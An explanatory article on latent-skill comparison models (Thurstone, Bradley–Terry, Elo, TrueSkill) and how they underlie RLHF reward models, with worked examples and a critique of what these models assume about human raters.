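# Learning rewards from human comparisons with latent-skill models, and where these models get the raters wrong

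## What the latent-skill model assumes about people who compare things

A latent-skill model is a statistical model for ranking things from the results of pairwise comparisons. It assigns each item a hidden number, the latent score, and assumes that each comparison adds random noise to both items' scores, so the item with the higher score usually wins. The scores can then be estimated by finding values that would have made the observed results likely. The idea dates from the 1920s, when psychologists used it to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting. Chess federations and online games use it to rate their players. AI developers now use the same mathematics to turn human judgements such as "answer A is better than answer B" into a reward, a number that training pushes an AI system to increase. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).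 The people who make the judgements are called raters here, though much of the literature calls them annotators or labellers.

### One judgement, made twice

Someone asks a chatbot for an overview of a topic and gets two answers side by side. One is a plain overview, and the other tailors everything to the person's profession, which the chatbot has on file. The person picks the tailored answer. Three days later, they see the same two answers, with no reminder of the earlier choice, and pick the plain one.

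Reversals like this are common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history, where only one answer drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer as before in 51 cases (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called an answer "much better" and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it only "slightly better".

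The latent-score explanation assumes that each answer has a fixed score. Each time a rater compares two answers, they perceive each score plus a random amount and pick the answer that seems higher. The random amounts may come from mood, attention or which paragraph the rater happened to notice. They rarely affect the choice when the scores are far apart but often decide it when the scores are close, which fits the lower repeat rate for slight preferences.

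A rater who repeats only 68% of their judgements may still pick the higher-scored answer 80% of the time. Suppose the rater picks that answer with probability p each time, that p is the same for every pair, and that the two occasions are independent. The chance of choosing the same side twice is then p² + (1 − p)², which equals 68% when p is 80%. The same calculation gives about 71% for the slight preferences and 85% for the strong ones. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only ten people and 75 pairs. The scale also had a middle option, so some of the 24 judgements that weren't repeated may have moved to "about the same" without switching sides. The researchers still dropped the slight preferences because of the inconsistency and used the 291 clear ones.

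### Where the formulas come from

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the same observation, that one observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. Thurstone concluded that the impression an item makes on the observer fluctuates around a most common value, and he placed each item on a scale at that value. He spaced the scale so that a single observer's impressions of an item would follow a bell curve, but he did not claim that they follow one on some scale already present in the mind. In his later *The Measurement of Value*, he called the unit of this scale "frankly subjective" and stressed that the law needs no physical measurement. The law can therefore apply to handwriting or chatbot answers as well as to lifted weights.

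The simplest version of his law, Case V, assumes that the impressions of all items fluctuate independently and by the same amount. Write s for an item's latent score and η for the performance noise, meaning the standard deviation of the random amount that joins the score in one comparison. The difference between two noisy scores then has standard deviation √2 η, and item i beats item j whenever that difference comes out positive:

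P(i beats j) = Φ((s_i − s_j) / (√2 η))

Here Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. Winn's *Modelling the outcome of games* gives the example of a match of the video game Halo between Jill, with a skill of 15, and Fred, with a skill of 12.5, where the performance noise is 5. The gap of 2.5 divided by √2 × 5 is about 0.35, and applying Φ gives Jill a 63.8% chance of winning. This probability depends only on the gap relative to the noise, so it stays the same if both skills rise by ten points or if the skills and the noise all double.

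The other standard formula has a tangled parentage. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who was working on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and their names stuck. It replaces the bell-curve area with a logistic curve:

P(i beats j) = logistic(s_i − s_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

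Under this model, the difference between two items' scores is the log-odds that the first beats the second, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the first wins. Log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, so odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. Anyone can check a set of comparisons against this rule.

The table shows what a score difference means in practice. It uses η = 1.128, which gives the two curves the same slope at zero. It also gives each difference in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, on the usual scale where a 400-point difference means odds of ten to one.

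| Score difference | In Elo points | Win rate, Bradley–Terry | Win rate, Thurstone Case V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 87 | 62.2% | 62.3% |
| 1 | 174 | 73.1% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 347 | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 521 | 95.3% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 695 | 98.2% | 99.4% |

The 80% from the repeated judgements corresponds to a Bradley–Terry difference of about 1.4. For close pairs, the choice between Bradley–Terry and Thurstone hardly matters, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually give very similar fits. They differ more for lopsided pairs. At a difference of 4, the weaker item wins about once in 56 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in 164 under Thurstone.

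Hamilton and colleagues also give a psychological explanation for each curve, taken from 1967 work by Thompson and Singh. Both explanations assume that an item produces many small impressions. If the rater goes by their average, the noise is Gaussian and Thurstone's formula follows. If the rater goes by the single strongest impression, the noise typically follows a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, which leads to Bradley–Terry. A rater could plausibly do either with a long chatbot answer, and because the two models fit almost identically, ordinary comparison data will seldom show which.

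Comparison models then spread beyond psychology. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* singles out food technology, marketing research and sports. In 1959 Arpad Elo developed his rating system for chess, which the world chess federation FIDE adopted in 1970. *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's paper on Microsoft's rating system for online games, points out that Elo with Gaussian noise is Thurstone's Case V and that the logistic version, which most current variants use, is Bradley–Terry.

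The same idea can be used to train AI systems. For *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and marked the better one. The researchers treated reward as the hidden factor behind those choices and fitted a reward function so that the difference in total reward between two clips predicted which one the person would pick. They themselves compared this to Elo points. With chatbots, people compare written answers instead of clips, and the fitted function is called a reward model. It is usually a neural network that gives a latent score to any prompt and answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, presents Bradley–Terry as the basis of the canonical reward model and describes the formula as a useful approximation of human preferences.

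### Working backwards from the results

Both formulas predict results from scores. A rating system or reward model must instead infer scores from results, and the terms for this come from Bayes' rule. The prior is what one believes about the scores before seeing a comparison. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result given a particular set of scores. Conditioning on the result means reweighting every possible set of scores by its likelihood, and the updated belief is the posterior. Rasmussen (2016), in *Introduction to Ranking*, writes this out for two players. The prior is a bell curve for each skill, the likelihood is Φ of the skill difference, and the posterior is the product of prior and likelihood, rescaled so that the total probability is one.

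Suppose answer A scores either one point above answer B or one point below it, and the two possibilities are equally likely at first. Under Bradley–Terry, a rater has a 73.1% chance of picking A if A is better and a 26.9% chance if B is, so after one vote for A, the posterior probability that A is better is 73.1%. A second vote for A would raise it to 88.1%, while a vote for B would return it to 50%.

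A surprising result changes beliefs more than an expected one does. Winn's *Inferring the players' skills* explains this for games. In the toy case, if confidence in A starts at 90%, a vote for A raises it by 6 points to 96%, while a vote for B lowers it by 13 points to 77%. The larger change is reasonable if the unexpected vote is noise of the kind the formula describes, but the calculation makes the same change if the rater misread the question.

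### What happens to the rater when the game becomes a rating task

The translation from games to human judgement looks almost mechanical.

| In the game | In the rating task |
|---|---|
| player | answer |
| skill | reward |
| performance in one match | how good the answer seems to the rater this time |
| match | one judgement of one pair |
| winner | the answer that the rater picks |
| the rules that decide who won | the rater |

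The problem is in the last row. A chess player's performance varies from day to day, so it makes sense to attach the noise to the player. But an answer is a fixed piece of text, so any variation from one judgement to the next comes from within a rater or between raters. Neither formula has a symbol for the rater. They contain only s for each item and, in Thurstone's version, η.

Hamilton and colleagues show that under Bradley–Terry each item's number of wins is a sufficient statistic. Given how often each pair was compared, the win totals contain all the information the comparisons provide about the scores. Deleting the rater names from the data therefore leaves the fitted scores unchanged, and a hundred judgements from one opinionated person count as much as one judgement each from a hundred people.

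Thurstone's original law was less exposed to this because he first meant it for a single observer who judges every pair many times. Rating tasks for AI systems can instead have many raters and few judgements per pair. In the study for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each participant judged pairs built from their own queries, and judged each pair only once, apart from the 75 repeats. One judgement cannot give a win rate for a pair, so the model has to be fitted to judgements pooled across pairs and people. Thurstone also extended the law to groups, and he thought it safe for handwriting unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

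*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises two further differences from chess. First, RLHF usually keeps only the score and discards the variation in how people evaluate an answer. Second, chess ratings update as more games are played, so later results can correct a wrong rating, while a reward model fitted once to a fixed set of comparisons may not allow such corrections.

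*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes Bradley–Terry more charitably, as a model of how a noisy or unreliable labeller produces answers. On this reading, the formula does represent a rater, but it assumes that every rater is unreliable in the same fixed way.

### The five assumptions

Using Thurstone's Case V on human judgements therefore requires five assumptions. The last three are almost guaranteed to hold in a video game, because the same software applies the same rule to every match. With human raters, they are claims about people, and any of them can be false.

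1. Each item has one score. A single number has to capture everything that matters about an answer, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C. Winn notes that even a game player might need separate numbers for attack and defence. An answer can be accurate and rude.

2. The noise is independent and Gaussian, with equal variance for every item. Bradley–Terry changes the shape of the noise and keeps the rest. Thurstone himself wrote that equal variance "should not be made without experimental test", and an ambiguous answer probably does draw a wider spread of impressions than a clear one.

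3. Raters are interchangeable. It makes no difference who judged which pair, because everyone perceives the same underlying scores with the same amount of noise. Where people actually want different things, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues, pooling their comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference. The single score that comes out reflects an aggregation rule, which depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and which model and loss function they used.

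4. Raters choose what they perceive as better, by the intended standard. For Thurstone the first requirement of any such measurement was to specify what the observers are to compare. A rater whose instructions say "accuracy" and who goes by length or tone breaks this assumption without any noise at all, and can do so with perfect consistency.

5. Raters report that choice sincerely. Players already strain the equivalent assumption in games: Herbrich and colleagues saw some of them protect or boost their ratings by picking opponents carefully, by ceasing to play or by cheating. A rater who knows that the answers will shape a system's behaviour may have a reason to misreport too, and the economics survey names such incentives as a known consequence of Bradley–Terry-style reward learning when preferences differ between groups.

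## Building the model and computing a posterior over skills

TrueSkill is a convenient system for learning how the inference works, because Herbrich and colleagues published all its assumptions and update equations. The inference has four steps.

1. Give each item a prior, a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Microsoft starts every player at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, which makes a skill below zero very unlikely.
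2. Add performance noise to each skill to get the item's performance in one comparison. Microsoft sets η to 25/6, half the prior's standard deviation.
3. Declare the item with the higher performance the winner.
4. Condition on the results that actually occurred.

Nearly all the difficulty lies in the last step.

### Why the exact posterior is not a bell curve

When an item wins, skills so low that a win would have been nearly impossible lose almost all their probability, while skills so high that a win was nearly certain keep theirs. The probability of winning rises with skill as a cumulative Gaussian, and multiplying the prior by it gives a lopsided curve. A bell curve can be described with two numbers, but Winn shows that this curve needs four and that each further game adds two more, so a player with a hundred games would need 202.

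TrueSkill stops this growth by replacing the exact posterior with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance. It uses that curve as the prior for the player's next game. Of all bell curves, this one is closest to the exact posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Games with teams or many players need a more careful calculation, because a distribution that is hard to compute with early on makes all the later ones hard to compute with too. Herbrich and colleagues therefore draw the model as a factor graph, a network that links each variable (a skill, a performance, a difference between performances) to the rules that connect it to the others. For each link, the algorithm computes a message, which summarises what one side of the graph implies about the variable at the other end. Multiplying all the messages that reach a skill gives its posterior.

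In *A solution*, Winn follows the messages through one game between Jill and Fred. Jill is fairly new, and her skill has mean 120 and standard deviation 40. Fred is established, and his skill has mean 100 and standard deviation 5. The performance noise is 5, and Jill wins.

1. Before the result, Jill's performance has mean 120 and variance 40² + 5². Fred's has mean 100 and variance 5² + 5².
2. Jill must have outperformed Fred. As a message about her performance, this is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 around 100 and then stays at 1 forever. It has no finite mean or variance for a bell curve to match.
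3. The algorithm multiplies the curve by Jill's own bell curve for this game, finds the bell curve with the same mean and variance as the product, and then divides Jill's curve out again. This leaves a message with mean 160.8 and standard deviation 40.2.
4. Performance noise widens the message to a standard deviation of 40.5. Multiplying it by Jill's prior gives her a new mean of 140.1 and a new standard deviation of 28.5.

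Fred's mean falls by only about 0.3, because his earlier games had already narrowed the estimate of his skill. The method is expectation propagation, which Minka introduced in 2001. One sweep through the graph is enough for a two-player game. Winn explains in *Extensions to the core model* that the approximate messages depend on one another in games with three or more players, so the algorithm recomputes them until they stop changing.

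### One update by hand

For two players and no draws, the message passing reduces to a few lines, which Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2008), in *TrueSkill Through Time*, write out. With W for the winner and L for the loser:

c² = 2η² + σ_W² + σ_L²

t = (μ_W − μ_L) / c

v = φ(t) / Φ(t) and w = v(v + t)

new μ_W = μ_W + (σ_W² / c) v

new μ_L = μ_L − (σ_L² / c) v

new σ² = σ² (1 − (σ² / c²) w), for each player

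Here c is the standard deviation of the performance difference before the game, including both the noise and the uncertainty about the two skills. The number t is positive if the favourite won and negative after an upset, and φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t. An upset makes v large. The factor w lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much the uncertainty shrinks.

Take two new players, A and B, each with mean 25 and standard deviation 25/3, and let A win.

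- σ² is 69.44 and η² is 17.36, so c² = 2 × 17.36 + 2 × 69.44 = 173.6 and c = 13.18.
- The means are equal, so t = 0, v = 0.399/0.5 = 0.798 and w = 0.798² = 0.637.
- Each mean moves by (69.44/13.18) × 0.798 = 4.2 points.
- Each variance shrinks by the factor 1 − 0.4 × 0.637 = 0.745, so each standard deviation falls from 8.33 to 7.19.

A's mean skill is now about 29.2 and B's is about 20.8. The means and standard deviations are exact for each player considered separately. The approximations are treating each player's curve as a normal distribution and storing the two curves separately.

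Because the step size is σ²/c, an item's mean moves further when its skill is more uncertain. Elo has no σ, so chess federations need a special rule for newcomers, such as treating a rating as provisional for the first 20 games. Microsoft also uses σ in its leaderboards, which show μ − 3σ instead of the mean. A new player starts at 0, and after this one game A would show 7.6 and B −0.8.

### Results that arrive later

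A third player, C, now enters with a mean skill of 25 and loses to B. The table gives the mean skills after both games, calculated in three ways.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, A–B game first | 29.2 | 25.0 | 19.3 |
| One pass, B–C game first | 30.7 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Both games together | 30.7 | 25.0 | 19.3 |

One-pass updating changes only the skill estimates of the two players in the latest game. After A beats B, A's mean stays at 29.2 whatever B does next, even though B's win over C is evidence that A beat a decent opponent. Joint inference conditions on both results and raises A's mean to 30.7. If B had lost to C, joint inference would have lowered A's mean to 28.3.

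TrueSkill stores a separate bell curve for each player, so it loses the correlation between their skills. After A beats B, that correlation is about 0.34 in the exact posterior, so if B turns out to be strong, A probably is too.

One-pass updating can produce errors larger than a point or two. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Landfried and Mocskos, 2025), a software paper with the same title as the chess study, gives an example in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Every player has one win and one loss, so all three should be equal. With prior mean 0, prior standard deviation 6 and noise 1, one-pass updating puts a at 3.3 after the first game and at −2.7 after the third, while b ends near 0. Joint inference puts all three at 0 with a standard deviation of 2.4, compared with 3.8 for a and 4.2 for b after one pass.

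Dangauthier and colleagues infer the skills jointly by going through the results repeatedly. Before the algorithm updates on a game again, it divides out that game's previous message, so that no result counts twice. They also pass messages from later years back to earlier ones. The calculation took under ten minutes on a Pentium 4 for about 3.5 million chess games between 206,059 players.

Winn defends the one-pass shortcut for a live service with millions of new games a day, where recomputing every player's skill after each game is infeasible. A developer with a fixed file of rater judgements doesn't have that problem. The order of the judgements usually carries no information about the answers, so an estimate that depends on that order contains an avoidable error.

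### Draws and drift

Raters often want to call two answers equally good, much as chess games can end in a draw. TrueSkill handles this with a draw margin, ε. An item wins only if its performance leads by more than ε, and any smaller gap is a draw. Two items of equal skill draw with probability 2Φ(ε / (√2 η)) − 1, and the designers choose ε to fit the observed share of draws. On Microsoft's scale, a 10% draw rate corresponds to a margin of about 0.7 points, and the 30.3% that Dangauthier and colleagues found in chess corresponds to about 2.3.

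A draw can be more informative than a win, because it places the performance difference close to zero, while a win shows only which side of zero it fell on. If A and B had drawn their first game, with a 10% draw rate, both means would have stayed at 25, but the standard deviations would have fallen to about 6.5 instead of 7.2. Dropping "about the same" judgements from a dataset may therefore remove some of the most useful ones, provided raters mean them literally and don't pick the middle option to avoid a decision.

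A single draw margin for everyone fits chess players poorly. Dangauthier and colleagues compared models by log-evidence, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all the observed results, where higher is better. A model with no skills, which always predicts the average rates of wins and draws, scored −4,228,005. Adding skills raised this to −3,953,997. Giving each player their own draw margin, and retuning some other settings, raised it to −3,661,813. The second improvement was slightly larger than the first, so how readily a player draws mattered about as much for the fit as how good the player is. Raters' willingness to call a tie could plausibly vary just as much.

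The model so far also assumes that skill never changes, so updating after each game narrows the estimate of a fixed skill rather than following a changing one. In *Allowing the skills to vary*, Winn reports that when Microsoft gave an early version to testers, some players improved a lot but their ratings stayed low. After many games, their standard deviations had become so small that new wins hardly moved the mean.

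To let the model track changing skills, a little variance is added to each skill before each game, (σ₀/100)² in TrueSkill's standard settings, where σ₀ is the prior's standard deviation. Winn tested this on an invented pool of 100 players, one of whom improved in steps while the rest stayed constant. The fixed-skill model lagged far behind the improving player, and its error band didn't contain the true skill. With the extra variance, the estimate followed the improvement much better. In chess, the log-evidence was higher for a moderate drift than for constant skills or skills unrelated from year to year. The fit changed little across a wide range of noise and drift settings and worsened mainly when the performance noise was too small.

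A written answer doesn't improve with practice, so the model doesn't need to let its score drift over time. Raters' standards may change, however, and comparisons can't always reveal this. Dangauthier and colleagues cite Rod Edwards, who built historical chess ratings, as pointing out that if two equal players learn the same breakthrough at the same time and play only each other, their results won't show that either has improved.

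### The same model as a program

A few lines of pseudocode can replace the equations.

```
skill(item):        draw once from Gaussian(25, 25/3), then remember it
performance(item):  skill(item) + a fresh draw from Gaussian(0, 25/6)
winner(i, j):       whichever of i and j has the higher performance

repeat many times:
    forget all skills
    if winner(A, B) is A and winner(B, C) is B:
        write down skill(A)
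```

The program uses rejection sampling: it draws random skills, simulates the games, discards every run whose results don't match the observed ones, and records A's skill from the rest. It keeps about 18% of runs, and A's average skill across them approaches 30.7, the figure from joint inference. This method needs no bell-curve approximation or factor graph, but it becomes impractical as data accumulates, since twenty independent even-odds results would leave about one run in a million. Practical systems use the same program with a more efficient sampler.

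The advantage is that changing an assumption means changing a line. Gerstenberg and Goodman (2012), in *Ping Pong in Church*, wrote such a program in Church, a programming language for probabilistic models. The game in their experiments was ping pong, and a later chapter, Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, introduces the same reasoning through tug-of-war. Each player's strength comes from a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. A team's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, and the stronger team wins. There is no Gaussian noise. Instead, each player has a 10% chance of being lazy in any game and then plays at half strength:

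```
performance(player):  skill(player)/2 with probability 0.1,
                      otherwise skill(player)
```

This line changes what we can infer from a win rate. A player of strength 11 loses to one of strength 10 only if the stronger player is lazy and the weaker one isn't, which happens 9% of the time, so the stronger player wins 91% of games. A player of strength 19 also wins 91% of games against the same opponent, because half of 19 is still less than 10. A player of strength 21 wins every game. A 91% win rate would determine the gap between two players under Thurstone's noise, but under the laziness rule it is consistent with any strength ratio between one and two, and more games between the same pair wouldn't narrow that range.

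Goodman and colleagues also sketch a version in which players choose their effort instead of being lazy at random, and may try less hard when the other team looks weak. A player's noise then depends on the opponent, which violates both the independence and Gaussian assumptions. A rater who skims whenever one answer looks obviously worse would violate independence in the same way.

### Do people reason like this themselves?

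Gerstenberg and Goodman tested whether their program predicts how people judge strength from a few match results. They showed 30 online participants 20 tournaments of three matches each and asked how strong player A was, on a slider from −50 to 50. The average judgements correlated with the program's predictions at 0.98, and the median correlation for individual participants was 0.92.

In some tournaments, A played only one match. In one of these, A beat B, and B then beat two other players. In another, A beat B, and B then lost to those two players. Participants rated A higher when B went on to win, as the program predicted. One-pass TrueSkill would give A the same score in both cases, so people were making the backward correction that it leaves out.

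One of the program's predictions failed. It rated A slightly higher when A beat B once and B then beat two others than when A beat B three times. Participants rated A about the same in both cases (26.2 and 27.8 on average), and only 16 of the 30 leaned in the predicted direction. The researchers suggest that people differed in how much weight they gave to laziness. A higher laziness rate in the program would match the average judgement, because a single win is easier than three to attribute to a lazy opponent.

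In a second experiment, 20 participants first judged A and then learned from a commentator who was always right that a particular player had been lazy in one match. The correlation was 0.97. Participants lowered A's rating considerably when they heard that B had been lazy in the only match against A, but hardly changed it when B had been lazy in one of three losses to A. Laziness in a match unconnected to A made no difference.

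These impressive fits support a narrower claim than "people are latent-skill models". The researchers had told participants that strength was fixed and that everyone had a 10% chance of underperforming, so participants got the noise assumption from the instructions. The researchers also standardised the judgements before comparing them with the program, which removed any disagreement about scale. Finally, the experiments tested how people infer strength from results they trust, not how much noise enters when people compare two items themselves.

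### TrueSkill against Elo on Halo 2

Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill on thousands of games from the Halo 2 beta test. Before each game, TrueSkill and a Gaussian version of Elo predicted the order of the teams, and the researchers measured the share each got wrong. Elo has no rule for teams or for more than two players, so the researchers averaged its updates over all the pairings in a game.

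Raw error rates are hard to interpret here because, if matchmaking works well, games are close, and even perfect knowledge of everyone's skill would leave an error rate near 50%. The researchers therefore added a challenge in which each system picked the 20% of games it considered closest and the other system had to predict their outcomes.

| Game mode | Elo, all games | TrueSkill, all games | Elo, on TrueSkill's picks | TrueSkill, on Elo's picks |
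|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free for All (8 players) | 32.14% | 30.82% | 38.30% | 35.64% |
| Small Teams (4 v 4) | 34.92% | 35.23% | 42.55% | 37.17% |
| Head to Head (1 v 1) | 33.24% | 32.44% | 40.57% | 30.83% |
| Large Teams (8 v 8) | 39.49% | 38.15% | 44.12% | 29.94% |

On the full set, TrueSkill's error rate is about a point lower than Elo's in three modes and 0.3 points higher in Small Teams. The paper gives no error bars, but Winn uses a set of 5,915 head-to-head Halo 2 games, and an error rate of one third on a set that size has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Scoring both systems on the same games makes the comparison more precise than that, but differences this small are still weak evidence. The challenge results are more convincing. TrueSkill made fewer errors in every mode, by 14 points in Large Teams, so the games it picked as close were harder to predict.

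A separate test checked whether draws cluster among the games that each system rates as close. TrueSkill did better than Elo in Free for All and Head to Head but failed in Small Teams. Herbrich and colleagues suspect that the cause is TrueSkill's assumption that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, since most games in this mode were Capture the Flag. They offer this explanation only for the draws, though it could also account for the error rates.

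TrueSkill treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances. Moserware, a programming blog with a detailed walk-through of the algorithm, calls this one of TrueSkill's most controversial features, because some members work harder than others and some teams perform better together than their members' individual skills suggest. Winn suggests that the maximum would be a better rule for a race in which only the fastest member counts. According to Microsoft, the successor, TrueSkill 2, instead adds data, using players' individual scores to weight their contributions to the team. Scoring a chatbot's answer as the sum of its accuracy, clarity and tone raises the same difficulty, because one invented citation can ruin an otherwise excellent answer.

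TrueSkill's clearest advantage over Elo was that its ratings converged faster. Graepel and Herbrich (2006) found that, across the whole Halo 2 population, Elo ratings were still bunched around the starting value when TrueSkill ratings had already spread out. The two distributions began to match among players with at least 50 games. Tracking uncertainty therefore helps most when each item has only a few comparisons, as is usual for chatbot answers.

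### Choosing the next comparison

Microsoft also needed a rule for deciding who should play whom. Herbrich and colleagues define match quality as the chance of a draw relative to the highest possible chance, for a very small draw margin:

q = √(2η² / c²) × exp(−(μ_i − μ_j)² / (2c²)), with c² = 2η² + σ_i² + σ_j²

Quality is highest, at 1, when the two means are equal and both skills are known exactly. The researchers note that close matches are enjoyable and also informative, because nobody learns much from a game whose result was obvious beforehand. They conclude that good matchmaking and good experimental design have the same goal. This suggests spending a rating budget on pairs of answers with similar estimated scores.

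That advice is correct for the means but can be wrong for the uncertainties. The next table applies the formulas to three pairs with equal means. A settled item has a standard deviation of 1.

| Pair | Match quality | Standard deviations before | After one win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two settled items | 0.97 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.99 and 0.99 |
| One new, one settled | 0.57 | 8.33 and 1.00 | 6.34 and 1.00 |
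| Two new items | 0.45 | 8.33 and 8.33 | 7.19 and 7.19 |

Comparing the pair with the highest match quality adds almost no information, because both scores are already known. Match quality is lower for uncertain pairs, which suits players who want a fair game but is wrong for a developer who wants to learn scores. A better rule for rating tasks is to choose pairs whose means are close relative to c and whose standard deviations are still large. The best opponent for measuring a single new answer is one of similar estimated quality whose score is already settled, which reduces the new answer's standard deviation to 6.34 instead of 7.19.

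## From scores for a few items to a reward function for any answer

TrueSkill can only rate players who have already played, which is enough for a game where the same people return for hundreds of matches. But a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, and training requires scores for huge numbers of answers that no rater will see. Developers therefore need a function that computes a score from the text of an answer.

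### Rating translation systems

Researchers were already applying TrueSkill to human judgements of text in 2014. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, a yearly competition, asked judges to rank five translations of a sentence, with ties allowed, and turned each ranking into ten pairwise comparisons. It then ranked the translation systems by their win rates. In *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014) objected that a system could rank highly just by meeting weak opponents. They instead fitted TrueSkill to the judgements, treating each system as a player.

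TrueSkill and win rates were tested on predicting whether a judge would call a new comparison a win, a loss or a tie. After 400 comparisons, TrueSkill was right 47.9% of the time and win rates 46.5%. After 6,400, the figures were 49.5% and 48.7%. There was little room for larger gains, because even the best possible prediction from the two systems' names would have been right only 52.5% of the time. TrueSkill also reduced the number of judgements needed by selecting comparisons between closely matched systems. It sorted 13 French–English systems into distinct groups with 25,000 comparisons, while the official evaluation used 80,000.

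The workshop, known as WMT, adopted the method, but its organisers called complete rankings "somewhat bogus" because many systems shared the same technology and the judgements contained cycles. They published groups of similar systems instead. According to Machine Translate's *Human evaluation metrics*, WMT used TrueSkill for its rankings from 2014 to 2016 and switched to averages of direct ratings in 2017.

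The ceiling of 52.5% exists because the model makes the same prediction about two systems for every sentence they translate. A system's worst translation gets the same score as its best. Sakaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that judges respond to properties of the sentences, which the model leaves out. That is acceptable in a competition between systems, but in RLHF all the answers to be scored may come from the one system being trained, so a score per system would be useless.

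### A network in place of the table

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the table of scores with a neural network. The network takes what the system observed and did at one moment and returns a reward. The score for a clip of behaviour is the sum of its rewards, so any clip can be scored, even one nobody has seen.

Three processes ran side by side:

1. The system acted in its environment and learned to increase the predicted reward.
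2. The algorithm picked pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and sent them to a person.
3. The network adjusted its weights to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

The raters were mostly contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they took three to five seconds per comparison. They could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. The researchers assumed a lapse rate (the share of comparisons that raters answer at random) of 10%.

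On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, by making 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so the differences between tasks may partly be luck.

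Human comparisons were usually somewhat less useful than artificial ones generated from the official reward, but on two tasks the raters improved the training by departing from that reward. On a task with a four-legged robot, the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped more than the official reward's bonus for standing. In the racing game Enduro, raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, so the system got useful feedback before it could overtake.

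### The loss is the Bradley–Terry likelihood

For a chatbot, developers usually take a trained language model, remove its final layer and attach a new one with a single output. This gives a reward r(x, y) for any prompt x and answer y. Write y_w for the answer the rater picked and y_l for the other. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of that choice is

logistic(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the n comparisons are independent, the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of n such terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise:

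loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln logistic(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This is the standard reward-model loss. Minimizing it means finding the network weights that make the raters' choices most likely under Bradley–Terry.

Much as in TrueSkill, a surprising result has a larger effect than an expected one. The loss is ln 2, or 0.69, if the network gives both answers the same score, 0.13 if it scores the winner two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the loser two points higher. The size of the gradient for each score is one minus the probability that the network gave to the actual choice, or 0.50, 0.12 and 0.88 in these three cases. Unlike TrueSkill's update, this gradient changes weights that all answers share, so one vote for a concise answer can raise the scores of thousands of other concise answers.

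In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of numbers that describe the answer. Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 statistical survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes these numbers from the language model (4,096 of them for a small Llama model). Fitting the weights is then logistic regression on the difference between the numbers for the two answers being compared.

### What the comparisons leave open

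The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in each comparison. If raters only compare answers to the same prompt, adding five points to every answer to one prompt doesn't change the loss, and each prompt can have a different constant added. So if a reward model gives 3 to an answer about tax law and 1 to a poem written for another prompt, the data contain no evidence that the tax answer is better. The gap comes from the network's starting weights, its structure and how it generalises.

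Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. In RLHF, the usual aim is to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, where the penalty is a coefficient τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ideal system then gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) × e^(r(x, y)/τ)

Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The constant doesn't cancel if a developer keeps only answers that score above a fixed threshold, because answers to prompts with larger constants pass more easily. Constants can also matter when a task unfolds over time. An extra point per step cancels when people compare two clips of equal length, but it rewards a system for making an episode last longer.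 "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) rescaled its predicted rewards to have mean zero and a constant spread, partly because the comparisons didn't determine the rewards' average level.

The unit of reward is also a convention, because win rates depend only on the size of the reward gap relative to the noise. Bradley–Terry fixes the scale of the noise, so a gap of one unit always means a 73.1% win rate.

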